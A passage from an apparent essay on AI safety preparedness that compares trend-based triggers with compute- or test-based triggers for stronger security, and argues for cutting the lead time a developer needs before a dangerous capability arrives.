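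Confirming that a trend has sped up can take longer than a developer's remaining margin. Even under ideal conditions, clear evidence of a doubled slope takes about three quarterly readings. If the pace has doubled, six months of waiting uses up a year of progress at the old rate. A developer with a year to spare can wait that long, but one whose latest safe start is three weeks away can't. Waiting is also a poor choice for inexpensive steps, such as designing a monitoring system or ordering equipment, because little is lost if the alarm is false.

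A trigger that doesn't depend on a trend avoids the problem of the break date. A company could require stronger security before it starts any training run above a certain size, or before it lets a model that passes a certain test run experiments on its own. It would know about either event in advance, because it schedules its training runs and decides what its models may do. METR recommended in May that Anthropic publish other kinds of evidence as leading indicators, and the share of research tasks that AI completes without help could be one.

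Triggers based on compute or test results can also fail. Compute is an imperfect guide to capability. For example, OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. A test that is too easy will set off the trigger too early, and one that is too unlike real research may never set it off. Someone also has to decide which result is dangerous, which is at least as hard as choosing a slope ratio. But an error in a test affects one decision about one model, and the company can correct the test before the next model, whereas it takes several more models to discover that a slope is wrong.

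The developer can also reduce L, the only quantity in the formula it directly controls. If it did enough work in advance to cut the remaining preparation from twelve months to six, it would have two months to spare for a capability two years away at the old pace, even if progress ran at 3x that pace. At 1.9x, the margin would grow from less than three weeks to more than six months, enough time for two more quarterly readings.
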